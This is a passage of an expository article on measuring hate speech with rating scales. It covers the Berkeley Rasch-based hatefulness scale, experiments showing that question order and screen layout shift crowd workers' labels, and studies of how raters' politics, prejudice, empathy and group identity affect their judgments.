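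Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch measurement requires the data to fit the model. Researchers are supposed to treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the idea being measured, rather than choose a more flexible model. This makes sense for a thermometer, which should be replaced if it is faulty, but it is riskier with people, because the model's good fit is then partly a result of removing raters who fit poorly. Showing the removed raters some of the same comments again would help to tell careless people from those with unusual views.

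### Five or six distinguishable levels

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comment scores, meaning that about 94% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between comments, as the model defines them, and the other 6% is error. A standard formula in Rasch analysis converts reliability into a number of distinguishable levels. The ratio of real spread to error is √(0.94 ÷ 0.06), or about 4. Multiplying this ratio by 4, adding 1 and dividing by 3 gives between five and six levels.

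The reference comments showed a similar pattern. Their average scores rose from each level of hate speech to the next, but barely distinguished hostility from dehumanisation, or violence from genocide. For example, a threat to hang somebody, classed as violence, scored 2.55, while a call to deport or kill everyone of a certain ethnicity in Los Angeles, classed as genocidal, scored 2.69. The researchers suggest merging each of these two pairs of levels, which would reduce the eight levels to six.

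The reliability of 0.94 is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, for two reasons. First, the researchers deliberately collected comments from across the whole scale, and a wider spread of scores raises reliability. If the real scores were half as spread out and the errors stayed the same size, reliability would fall to about 0.80. Second, the model treats a rater's answers about one comment as independent evidence, but someone who misses a joke may get all ten answers wrong for the same reason. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and recommend a model that allows for it.

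The estimated difficulties of the questions were close to what the researchers expected. The table also shows how many answer options the project kept in the later version by Sachdeva and colleagues.

| Question | Difficulty (2020) | Options kept (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or positive sentiment | −2.62 | 5 of 5 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5 of 5 |
| Attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 4 of 5 |
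| Insults | −0.94 | 4 of 5 |
| Inferior or superior status | −0.51 | 2 of 5 |
| Dehumanises | 0.61 | 2 of 5 |
| Humiliates | 0.63 | 3 of 5 |
| Is hate speech | 0.86 | 2 of 3 |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 2 of 5 |
| Calls for mass killing | 3.11 | 2 of 5 |

A question gets a high difficulty if raters rarely choose its more hateful options, even for comments with high scores. The order of difficulty is reassuring, but it is therefore not direct evidence that raters consider calls for mass killing the most hateful. A question about whether an insult rhymes would also have come out as very difficult.

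### Why the researchers merged answers

Most of the merging was in the more extreme questions. Answer options work properly if each is the most likely choice somewhere along the scale. As comments get more hateful, raters should move from "disagree" to "neither" and then to "agree". The τ values for a question should therefore increase from each option to the next.

Suppose a question has only three options, "disagree", "neither" and "agree", and τ is +1 for moving from "disagree" to "neither" but −1 for moving from "neither" to "agree". Then "neither" is never the most likely answer. Even where "disagree" and "agree" are equally likely, raters choose "neither" only about 16% of the time. The middle option doesn't mark a separate level of hatefulness, so the researchers merge it with one of its neighbours.

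It makes sense that this happened with the genocide question, because a comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't, and it is hard to say what "strongly agree" adds to "agree". Some raters may have chosen "strongly agree" to express certainty and others to express disgust. Kennedy and colleagues also blame the wording of the options and recommend clearer, more objective ones.

Krippendorff's alpha rose for every question whose options the researchers merged, with large increases for status, dehumanisation and violence. However, merging "agree" with "strongly agree" removes all disagreement between raters who chose one and those who chose the other, so the increase doesn't show that raters understood the comments any better. High agreement also doesn't show that the options work. Sachdeva and Boudol placed language models on the same scale and found an alpha of 0.76 for the models'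 answers about violence, although the τ values for that question were out of order.

Merging also changes how much each question counts. In a Rasch model, if the same raters answer the same questions about two comments, the comment with the higher total gets the higher score, regardless of which questions the points came from. With the options in the table, a rater can add up to four points for negative sentiment but only one for a call for mass killing. The project therefore still has the weakness of simply adding up answers.

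This does little harm as long as comments that rate high on the most severe questions also rate high on the milder ones. Almost everyone who thinks that a comment calls for mass killing will also find it negative, disrespectful and hostile, so it gets those points too. But a calm, courteous argument for violence might score lower than a stream of insults. The model can flag such a comment as a poor fit, but the comment's score will still be too low.

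### Predicting the score from the text

Kennedy and colleagues also trained software to estimate the scores of new comments. They compared two methods, both based on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. The simpler one predicts the score directly from the text. The other predicts a rater's ten answers from the text and the rater's severity, and the Rasch model then converts the answers into a score.

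For the second method, the researchers also drew many sets of answers at random according to the predicted probabilities, and used all of them to estimate the score. If the software had kept only the most likely answer to each question, the totals could have taken just 33 values, and a confident "no" would have counted the same as a doubtful one. The benefit of drawing more sets began to level off at 16 to 32.

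| Method | Correlation with the score | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the ten answers | 0.843 | 1.117 | 0.849 |
| Predicting the score directly | 0.839 | 1.078 | 0.861 |

Using the ten answers is about as accurate as the direct method. It improves the correlation by only 0.004 and slightly reduces the average error, but the direct method has a lower root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes.

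A better argument for predicting the ten answers is that they make the predicted score easier to check. A moderator can see whether a high score comes from predicted insults or a predicted call for violence. But the quality of this explanation depends on how accurate the predicted answers are, and a correlation with the final score doesn't show how accurate each answer is.

Both methods did much better than Jigsaw's Perspective API, whose toxicity score had a correlation of 0.655 with the hatefulness score and whose score for attacks on identity had a correlation of only 0.423. The comparison favours the Berkeley software, which was trained on comments rated with the same instrument. Perspective was also not designed to distinguish supportive speech from neutral speech, a distinction that is part of the Berkeley scale.

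The researchers also asked whether the hate speech question alone would have been enough. The share of raters who called a comment hate speech correlated only 0.60 with the comment's score. They conclude that the score contains about three times as much information, but this assumes that the score is the right standard, which is what needs to be shown. We should also expect a low correlation because the share of "yes" answers can't fall below zero, so a neutral comment and a very supportive one get the same share if nobody calls either hate speech.

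### Is hatefulness a single dimension?

The scale's most basic assumption is that comments can be placed on one line from support to genocide. The ten questions had infit values between 0.85 and 1.10, which suggests that the line describes most answers reasonably well. But the researchers calculated these values after removing raters who did not fit the model and merging answer options that did not work.

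The friendly end of the scale looks especially doubtful. In the original theory, counterspeech was further from hate than supportive speech. Yet a counterspeech post arguing that Muslims pose almost no danger to Americans scored −0.82, while a friendly offer to listen from someone who said they were bisexual scored −2.99. Counterspeech often has to mention an accusation to reject it, and the writer may be angry with the people who made it, so its tone can be negative even when it defends a group. Swapping the two levels makes the theory fit the scores better, but it doesn't show that warmth and opposition to hate are the same quality.

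The questions also leave out much of what people may consider when they judge hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) drew on interviews with seven researchers to identify eight aspects of hate speech, including the speaker, the context, the intention and the impact. The Berkeley raters saw each comment on its own and answered questions mostly about its content.

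*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against a single dimension. Ten raters said whether each of 3,000 Italian comments about immigration was racist. Individual raters called between 379 and 1,575 of the comments racist, so their thresholds clearly differed. But the model could also sort raters into groups, each with its own ordering of the comments, and it found two groups, of six and four raters, whose scores for the comments had a correlation of 0.60.

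If the raters had differed only in severity, both groups should have put the comments in nearly the same order. The groups mostly agreed about offensive stereotypes and neutral news. They disagreed more about comments with political terms, where opinion was harder to separate from hostility.

Ten people with similar backgrounds are too few to show how many such groups exist in the public. The published comparison also covers two versions of the model that each have two dimensions, so it doesn't show how much worse a single dimension would have predicted the answers. Still, the fitted model used two dimensions when it could have used one.

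The Italian ratings also suggest that a rater's severity can vary along the scale. By the published estimates, one rater would call a comment of average racism racist about 8% of the time, while another in the same group would do so about 44% of the time. For a comment 1.2 standard deviations above average, both would say "racist" about 90% of the time. A single severity value for each rater can't describe two people who differ this much on doubtful comments but agree on clear cases. The Rasch model doesn't allow for such differences because it assumes that everyone's answers respond equally strongly to a change in hatefulness.

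### One severity for every target

The adjustment for severity also works only if a rater is equally severe whichever group a comment attacks. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that raters tended to judge attacks on their own racial group as more hateful, so their severity often varied with the group attacked. A comment's score can therefore still depend on which raters saw it, even after the adjustment.

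One solution is to estimate severity separately for each target. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model to the posts mentioning each of eight social groups, which gave each participant eight severity estimates. In the Berkeley project, however, dividing 26 comments among eight groups would leave about three per group, so the estimates would be very uncertain.

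Like averaging, the adjustment can't remove a prejudice that all the raters share, because each rater's severity is measured only relative to the other raters. All the raters were crowd workers in the United States. Over 80% were white, and nearly half had some graduate education. The list of protected groups came from US law on hate crimes.

Kennedy and colleagues describe their scale as independent of the particular raters, comments and questions, a property the model has when its assumptions hold. Raters in India or Nigeria might still put the same comments in a different order, and the researchers say that even other English-speaking countries would need a broader theory of hate speech.

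### Choosing a zero and a cut-off

The position of zero on the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every comment's score and every question's difficulty would leave the predicted answers unchanged. The ten difficulties in the 2020 version add up to zero, so a score of 0 marks the average difficulty of the questions, not the point at which a comment becomes hateful. Replacing the genocide question with a milder one would move the zero point.

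With each additional point on the scale, the odds that a rater chooses the more hateful of two neighbouring options rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The step from 0 to 1 therefore changes these odds by the same factor as the step from 2 to 3, but the corresponding differences in harm and in readers' feelings may not be equal.

Someone therefore still has to decide where hate speech begins. UC Berkeley suggests treating scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech, scores below −1 as counterspeech or supportive speech, and scores in between as neutral or ambiguous. With these cut-offs, the example of counterspeech at −0.82 would count as neutral or ambiguous.

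The cut-off of 0.5 is also lower than the raters' answers suggest. The hate speech question had a difficulty of 0.86 in 2020. If that value still holds and the question is treated as yes or no, a rater with a severity of 0 would call a comment with a score of 0.5 hate speech only 41% of the time. A platform that wants to miss as little hate speech as possible may prefer the 0.5 cut-off, while one that deletes posts automatically may want a higher one.

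Any cut-off will also misclassify some comments because the scores contain error. The scores had a standard deviation of about 2.06, so a reliability of 0.94 implies a typical error of 2.06 × √0.06, or about 0.5. A comment scored 0.8 could easily have a true score on the other side of the cut-off.

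## Experiments with question order and screen layout

A post's rating can depend on details such as which question comes first or whether two questions share a screen, even with a good scale and a sensible cut-off. Survey researchers have studied such details for decades, and their findings probably apply to rating posts, which is much like filling in a questionnaire. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should learn from this work, because few of them have training in collecting data.

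### Why order and layout change answers

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from survey research in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although anyone who wouldn't forbid them ought to allow them. Such changes affect answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts, and whether a post is hateful is at least partly a matter of opinion.

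People also compare a post with the questions and posts that came before it. An insult may look mild after a death threat, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In an assimilation effect, the second post seems more like the first. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence in three datasets that crowd workers' answers depend on the item just before, and they describe both effects. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect in their own scoring, tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

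If all raters see the posts in the same order, a contrast effect pushes their ratings of a post in the same direction, so they may agree closely on a distorted rating. If each rater sees a different random order, the distortions mostly cancel out in the average but add to the disagreement between raters, so alpha can be lower even though the average is better.

People also try to save effort, for example by choosing the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call "satisficing". Some people even give false answers to shorten the survey. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, calls this motivated misreporting and notes that it can also happen when people label data for money. Some of the Berkeley raters who hardly ever reported a target group may have done this.

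### Hate first or offence first

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested the effect of the task's structure on hate speech labels. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe the set-up in a set of slides. The researchers had 1,007 crowd workers label the same 20 tweets, using one of three formats:

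- one question with three options: hate speech, offensive language or neither
- a yes/no question about hate speech, followed by one about offensive language if the answer was "no"
- a yes/no question about offensive language, followed by one about hate speech if the answer was "yes"

Each format also had a version with a "don't know" option. Kern and colleagues report the shares of tweets that raters labelled as hate speech and as offensive language. The last column shows the remaining share.

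| Format | Hate speech | Offensive, not hate speech | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offence question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The share labelled hate speech was 7.3 percentage points higher when the hate question came first. Part of this gap could arise even if everybody answered honestly and the order itself had no effect. When the offence question comes first, a rater who considers a tweet polite but hateful answers "no" and never reaches the hate question.

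The question order also changes which answer lets raters finish a tweet sooner. When the hate question comes first, "yes" ends the work on that tweet, while "no" leads to another question. When the offence question comes first, "no" ends it. Raters in a hurry would therefore produce more hate speech labels in the first case and more "neither" labels in the second. The labels followed this pattern, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from the others.

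The order of the tweets may have mattered even more. According to the slides, raters labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This is the contrast effect that Hada and colleagues hoped to reduce with best-worst scaling. There were only 20 tweets in all, so the middle group was small and the size of the effect on other tweets is uncertain.

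A strong contrast effect would be a problem for active learning, in which software selects the posts whose labels are likely to be most informative. If it selects several very hateful posts in a row, the next post may seem milder than it otherwise would. Beck recommends random order for most tasks, but says active learning can save enough labelling to justify some distortion.

### Five layouts for the same 3,000 tweets

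Kern and colleagues ran the experiment without the skipping and with many more tweets. They took 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection and recruited 917 raters in the United States through Prolific, a crowd work platform. They randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts and collected three ratings per tweet in each layout. Every rater judged up to 50 tweets and answered both questions about each.

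All raters first read the same definitions and examples, so differences between the layouts cannot be due to whether raters saw a definition, the factor the German survey tested.

In the first layout, the tweet appeared with three options, "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither", and raters could tick both "hate speech" and "offensive language". In two others, raters answered the two questions about each tweet on consecutive screens, with the hate question first in one layout and the offence question first in the other. In the last two, raters answered one question about all their tweets and then went through the same tweets again with the other question.

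| Layout | Raters | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 184 | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 183 | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 182 | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All hate questions, then all offence questions | 179 | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All offence questions, then all hate questions | 189 | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The percentages are shares of the roughly 9,000 ratings collected with each layout. The tweets and definitions were the same in all five layouts, but the highest share of hate speech is a quarter larger than the lowest. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), which compares these ratings with those of language models, reports a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across the layouts.

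Each layout had different raters, so the share of hate speech labels would vary somewhat even if layout had no effect. In the 2022 experiment, differences between raters accounted for 3% of the variation in labels. If the same is true here, chance would typically produce a gap of about one percentage point between two layouts. Chance can't plausibly explain the 6.7-point gap between the layouts with the highest and lowest shares.

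The effect of order is less certain. With two screens per tweet, asking about hate first raised the share of ratings that labelled a tweet hate speech by only 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93 for this gap, which would make it very unlikely to be chance, but that value looks too high. Treating all 17,950 ratings as independent gives about 2.1, and accounting for the many ratings from each person should lower it further. The gap was similar, at 1.7 points, when raters answered one question about all the tweets before the other. Both gaps go the same way, so a small effect of order is plausible. But they are far smaller than the 7.3 points in the 2022 experiment, which suggests that much of that gap came from skipping questions, although the different tweets may also have contributed.

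The distance between the two questions seems to matter more. The share of tweets labeled hate speech was 26.8% with both questions on one screen, 28.9% on average with the questions on two screens in a row, and 32.7% on average when raters finished one question for all tweets before starting the other. Kern and colleagues suggest that people who consider both categories at once may pay too much attention to the difference between them. A rater who has just thought about what makes a tweet merely offensive may be less likely to call it hate speech. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

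Satisficing may also have lowered the figures for the single screen, as some raters probably ticked one box and moved on. This would explain why that layout had the lowest share of offensive language. It explains the low share of hate speech less well, because the hate speech option came first and these raters should have been more likely to tick it. The researchers say they should have added a version with the options in reverse order.

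The instructions may also have contributed. They defined offensive language as language that does *not* meet the requirements of hate speech, but gave an example of a tweet that was both. A rater who followed the definition would tick only one box, and the conflict is easier to notice when both boxes are on the same screen.

The tweets were also unusually likely to show such effects. The three original raters had disagreed on nearly two thirds of them, because Kern and colleagues chose tweets with different levels of disagreement. Small differences in how a question is presented can change someone's answer about a doubtful tweet but rarely about a clear one. The gaps would probably be smaller in percentage points in a random sample of tweets, which would contain mostly clear cases.

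### Majority labels from different layouts

Kern and colleagues also found the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared these labels between pairs of layouts. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. A research team that chose another layout could therefore have labeled many of the tweets differently.

However, the team would also have got different labels if it had kept the layout and recruited three other people. If 60% of the public would call a tweet hate speech, most of a random group of three raters will call it hate speech about 65% of the time, so two such groups will give it different majority labels about 46% of the time.

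This ordinary disagreement could account for most of the low alphas. Suppose that individual ratings have an alpha of 0.4, that 30% of them are "yes", and that the share of people who would call a tweet hateful varies from tweet to tweet following a beta distribution. Majority labels from two groups using the same layout would then have an alpha of only about 0.55, in the middle of the range that Kern and colleagues found. To isolate the effect of layout, they would have needed a second group of raters for at least one layout.

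The shares of hate speech in the five layouts are much cleaner evidence, because each combines the answers of about 180 people. But when the layouts are compared in pairs, labels from the one with all the hate questions in the second half agreed least with the others about hate speech, with alphas of 0.48 to 0.51. Ordinary disagreement between raters should affect all five layouts about equally, so something about this layout probably made the hate ratings different or less careful. Kern and colleagues suspect that raters were tired or bored by the second half.

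### Detectors trained on each layout

To find out whether these differences affect detectors trained on the ratings, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, separately on the ratings from each layout. Each time, they trained it on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the remaining 750. They kept all three ratings of each tweet instead of reducing them to a majority label, and repeated the training ten times to average out chance differences between runs.

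They measured success by balanced accuracy. For hate speech, this is the average of the share of "hate speech" ratings the model matched and the share of other ratings it matched. Guessing gets 0.5. A perfect score was impossible, because a model that gives a tweet one label must contradict at least one rater whenever the three disagree.

| Layout of the training ratings | Balanced accuracy, hate speech | ROC-AUC, hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive language |
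|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 0.690 | 0.806 | 0.772 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 0.681 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| All hate questions, then all offence questions | 0.701 | 0.801 | 0.797 |
| All offence questions, then all hate questions | 0.696 | 0.794 | 0.794 |

These results come from a test on the combined ratings from all five layouts. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen tweet with a "hate speech" rating than to one without. It differs very little between layouts, so the models ranked the tweets about equally well. The detector with the lowest balanced accuracy for hate speech, 0.681, had a typical ROC-AUC, so its lower accuracy probably came from a worse cutoff for labeling tweets as hate speech rather than from worse ranking.

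No layout was best for both hate speech and offensive language. All ten training runs used the same ratings, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new raters. The gap of 0.023 between the best and worst detectors may not reappear if the experiment is repeated.

Models did no better when their training and test ratings came from the same layout, although they should have if each layout had taught them a distinct idea of hate speech. The detectors also agreed with one another about hate speech more than the majority labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84. They seem to have learned mostly what the thousands of ratings had in common across layouts. Still, if two detectors each call 30% of tweets hateful, an alpha of 0.8 means they disagree on about 8% of tweets. Some of this disagreement would also occur between detectors trained on ratings from two groups of people who used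 the same layout.

The screen layout used to collect the *test* ratings made a clearer difference. Hate speech detectors scored highest on ratings from the single screen, while offensive language detectors scored below average on them. The same detector can therefore score higher or lower depending on how the test ratings were collected, so comparing scores from two papers is risky.

The experiment gives little sign that an unusual layout greatly reduces a detector's balanced accuracy, at least with BERT and English tweets. An older network that the researchers also trained produced broadly similar differences. But balanced accuracy doesn't measure how many posts a detector flags, which a platform would care about. A model trained on ratings with 33.5% hate speech may well flag more posts than one trained on ratings with 26.8%. Kern and colleagues do not report how many tweets each model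 labelled as hateful.

### Item, rater and situation

These experiments mix several sources of variation, which Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate with a statistical framework. They treat a label as a measurement that depends on five things. (The letters do not have the same meanings as in the Rasch model.)

- μ (mu) is the meaning of the post that people in general share.
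- δ (delta) is a rater's own stable interpretation of that post. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, while another never does.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of the post for everyone. "Oh, that's just perfect" may be sincere or sarcastic, and people may contradict themselves when they read it again.
- ρ (rho) is a rater's general tendency across posts, such as strictness or a habit of missing sarcasm.
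- σ (sigma) is the situation, such as tiredness or distraction, which can make the same person answer differently on another occasion.

The parts need different remedies. Clearer guidelines may help with difficult posts, and shorter sessions may help with tiredness, but neither will make two people interpret a post the same way. Whether δ counts as an error depends on whether raters are supposed to follow a rulebook or give their own view.

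To separate the parts of a rating, researchers need data that a typical collection lacks. Some raters have to judge the same posts twice so that researchers can distinguish stable interpretations from lapses of attention. The shared meaning and the difficulty are both properties of the post, so researchers also need further evidence of the right answer to separate them.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a collection that has such evidence but is unrelated to hate speech. In 500 cases, four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in these later judgments came from each source. On the model's scale, the variance was 1.16 for the person judging,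 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for particular pairs of raters and 0.02 for the person who had written the label.

They conclude that disagreement comes more from stable differences between people than from difficult items. But with only four people, the estimate of how much they differ is very imprecise. The tiny figure for the writers also suggests that the four produced labels of similar quality and differed mainly in how readily they approved an explanation. The 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean that some raters think alike, because the pairs included raters judging their own work, which they may have found more convincing than other people's.

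The evidence for an effect of the situation is weaker still. The researchers needed two measurements of each answer, but they got them by scoring the same label twice, once with the verdict on its explanation and once without. Two scores of the same label cannot show whether a rater was tired that day.

The framework does not yet include layout, which Chew and colleagues leave to future work along with the order of posts. If everybody uses the same screen, a shift that affects all posts and raters equally becomes part of μ and looks like a property of the posts. Adding raters or asking the same people again on the same screen would not reveal it. Kern and colleagues therefore suggest varying the layout during data collection. If a team randomly gives half its raters one layout and half another, it can measure the shift between the layouts, and its labels no longer depend entirely on one design.

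## How ratings vary with the rater and over time

Layout and question order can shift everyone's answers, but they don't explain why two people disagree about a post shown to both in the same way. If the two have different standards, traits such as their politics or experience may predict who is stricter, and each should give much the same answers when asked again. Researchers have often looked for such predictors but have rarely asked the same people twice.

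### Countries

Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*, had crowd workers from 50 countries score the same social media comments for toxicity. They collected 18,125 ratings. The differences between countries were highly significant, but individual raters differed more than countries did.

A difference can be highly significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, and still be small. The study averaged about 360 ratings per country. If these were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step within each country, a country's average would typically be off by only 0.05 steps, so a gap of 0.2 steps between two countries would probably be real. But two people from the same country would differ by 1.1 steps on average, so knowing where a rater lives would hardly help to predict their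 rating.

Crowd workers are also not typical of their countries, and some may have been reading in a second language, so differences between countries' ratings may partly reflect fluency. Because the workers scored toxicity, they may have disagreed more about rudeness than about attacks on groups.

### Gender and agreement with a statement

*FEMHATE*, the dataset behind *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, contains 400 statements about women. Forty women and 40 men judged how hateful each statement was and whether they agreed with it, according to a summary by Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*. The *FEMHATE* researchers found that women and men judged extreme cases consistently. They also found a strong relationship between raters' agreement with a statement and how hateful they judged it, with low agreement a prerequisite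 for hate speech.

People rarely call a statement hateful if they believe it, but they may reject a statement because it is false, such as a wrong figure for the number of women in parliament, without finding it hateful.

People may well excuse hateful statements they agree with, but a strong correlation between agreement and perceived hatefulness across 400 statements does not establish this. Almost everyone rejects a demand to take away women's right to vote and finds it hateful, while almost everyone accepts that women can be good engineers and nobody finds that hateful. Statements like these produce a strong correlation even if no rater's opinion affects their judgement. A better test is to compare people who judge the *same* statement and see whether those who agree with it find it less hateful.

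Rodriguez, Celniker and Ditto (2019), in *Hate Speech Is in the (left) Eye of the Beholder*, looked at political opinion in two studies with a total of 2,235 people. The tendency to see statements against one's own views as hateful appeared mostly among left-leaning participants. They may be quicker to condemn their opponents, or the statements they opposed may have attacked groups more often than the statements conservatives opposed. These explanations are hard to separate without statements that are equally hostile to groups on both sides.

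### Prejudice and free speech

In *Hate Speech Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Roussos and Dovidio (2018) studied how people judge racially motivated threats of violence. According to a summary in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, people with more prejudice against Black people were more likely to invoke freedom of speech when the target was Black, and less likely to consider the act a hate crime. People with little prejudice considered an act against a Black target less protected by free speech, and more clearly a hate crime, than one against a white target.

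The second result makes it harder to describe the disagreement as one between prejudiced and neutral raters. Raters with little prejudice may have taken history into account, since threats against Black Americans recall a long record of violence. Whether history should affect the rating depends on the definition used, including whether it treats dominant groups as possible targets.

People do not seem to apply free speech as a fixed principle. Lynch (2017), in *Research shows prejudice, not principle, often underpins 'free-speech defense' of racist language*, reports that the psychologists Mark White and Christian Crandall found a correlation of 0.43 between racial prejudice and defending racist speech on free-speech grounds. Prejudice therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in this defence (0.43²), which is a lot for a single attitude. According to White and Crandall's abstract,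 reprinted by the blog beSpacific, three experiments found no evidence that prejudiced people were protecting their self-image, but two suggested that they were protecting their own freedom to express such views.

*Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, reports two online studies of toxicity ratings by politically diverse participants. According to a summary by Hettiachchi and colleagues, raters who were conservative or held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity than others did in language attacking Black people, and more in African American English.

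### Empathy and attitudes to immigrants

In the summer of 2023, researchers in Austria asked 1,522 people how serious they found six kinds of hostile language in posts about immigrants. Participants rated each kind, from vulgar language to threats, on a scale from 1 (not at all serious) to 5 (very serious). The sample matched the population by gender, age and education. About two months later, 1,033 of the participants answered again.

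The table shows how well each characteristic predicted the second rating with the others held constant. A value of 0.19 means that people one standard deviation higher on that characteristic gave ratings 0.19 standard deviations higher.

| Characteristic | Effect on the second rating |
|---|---|
| First rating | 0.36 |
| Tendency to suffer with others | 0.19 |
| Anti-migrant attitudes | −0.13 |
| Age | 0.09 |
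| Being a woman | 0.07 |
| Belief in equality between groups | 0.07 |
| Leaning to the political right | −0.07 |
| University degree | 0.01 |

The effect of a university degree was too small to distinguish from zero. Two related traits also had no clear effect: a tendency to mirror other people's feelings and a preference for some groups to dominate others. Belief in equality made less difference among people who tended to suffer with others, perhaps because those people already gave high ratings.

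Surveying people in two waves does not establish that empathy *causes* higher ratings. People's first and second ratings had a correlation of only 0.55, so the first rating measures their lasting opinion imprecisely. Someone's empathy score can therefore help predict their second rating just by adding information about the opinion they already held in the first wave.

The participants rated descriptions, such as "Expressions that discriminate against certain groups of people", rather than actual posts. Someone who dislikes immigrants can condemn discrimination in general and still not recognise it in a complaint about crime, so the effect of anti-migrant attitudes on ratings of real posts could be stronger than −0.13. The link with empathy, however, would be exaggerated by people who like to choose high numbers, because they will seem both more empathetic and more concerned about hate.

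### Labelling misogyny

Hettiachchi and colleagues compared raters' attitudes with their judgements of real tweets. They recruited 109 crowd workers in the United States and used 140 tweets addressed to public figures. The researchers, who included an expert on discrimination law, had labelled 50 of the tweets as hate speech against women. Each worker first answered a binary question about 15 tweets, then sorted another 15 into five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". The workers also filled in questionnaires on sexism, morality and personality.

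Agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.15 in the first task and 0.16 in the second when the researchers counted all five kinds as hate speech. In the first task, left-leaning workers marked 28.9% of tweets as hate speech and right-leaning workers marked 41.5%. Left-leaning workers matched the researchers' labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for right-leaning workers and 57.5% for those in the centre.

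Only 36% of the tweets were hate speech by the researchers' labels, so a worker who answered "not hate speech" every time would have matched about 64% of the labels, more than the average right-leaning worker did. Answering "no" more often therefore raises a worker's matching rate even if the answers are random. If both groups had chosen at random which tweets to answer "yes" to, left-leaning workers would have matched about 56% of the labels and right-leaning workers about 52%. Nearly half of the actual gap between the groups therefore comes from how often they said "yes".

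Benevolent sexism is the belief that women are delicate or pure and need men's protection. Workers who scored higher on it marked more tweets as hate speech, with correlations of 0.34 in the first task and 0.50 in the second. Perhaps people who want to protect women are quicker to see an attack on them. But their labels also matched the researchers' less often.

Carelessness could explain much of this. Someone who clicks at random marks half the tweets as hate speech in the first task and 83% in the second, where five of the six options are kinds of hate speech. On a questionnaire, random clicking produces scores near the middle of the scale. Those scores are relatively high for sexism if attentive people mostly reject sexist statements, and relatively low for conscientiousness if attentive people mostly describe themselves as reliable. A few random clickers would therefore make it appear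 that raters with higher sexism scores mark more tweets as hate speech and that raters with higher conscientiousness scores mark fewer.

If so, both links should be stronger in the second task, and they were. The correlation between conscientiousness and hate labels went from −0.22 to −0.48. The share of tweets workers marked as hate speech also rose, from about 36% to 59%, although both sets came from the same 140 tweets. The researchers had removed nine people who failed attention checks, but they used only two checks. Real differences in attitude may remain, but this study can't show how large they are.

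### Attacks on a rater's own group

Sachdeva and colleagues, who found that the Berkeley raters tended to judge attacks on their own racial group as more hateful, measured this tendency by adding a term to the Rasch model:

log(p_k ÷ p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ + μ

The new term, μ (mu), depends on the combination of the rater's racial group and the group the comment targets. If μ is positive, raters from that racial group choose more hateful options for comments about that target group than their usual severity and the comment's score would predict. The term multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring options by e^μ.

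Eight groups of raters and eight groups of targets gave 64 values of μ to estimate from 55,603 ratings. For white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, the value for comments about their own group was clearly above zero. It was not clearly above zero for Latinx raters, even though they gave many ratings, or for the smallest groups. Most of the values for comments about other groups were too small to distinguish from zero.

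The researchers also estimated two severities for each of 4,276 raters, one from comments about Black people and one from comments about white people. The difference between the two shows which set of comments the rater judged more harshly. For the typical Black rater, the odds of choosing the more hateful option were 1.42 times as high for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful comment about white people, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the typical white rater, the odds were 0.97 times as high, which would lower a 50% chance to 49%.

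These are modest effects. On the hatefulness scale, the factor of 1.42 corresponds to 0.35 points, while comments typically vary by about 2 points.

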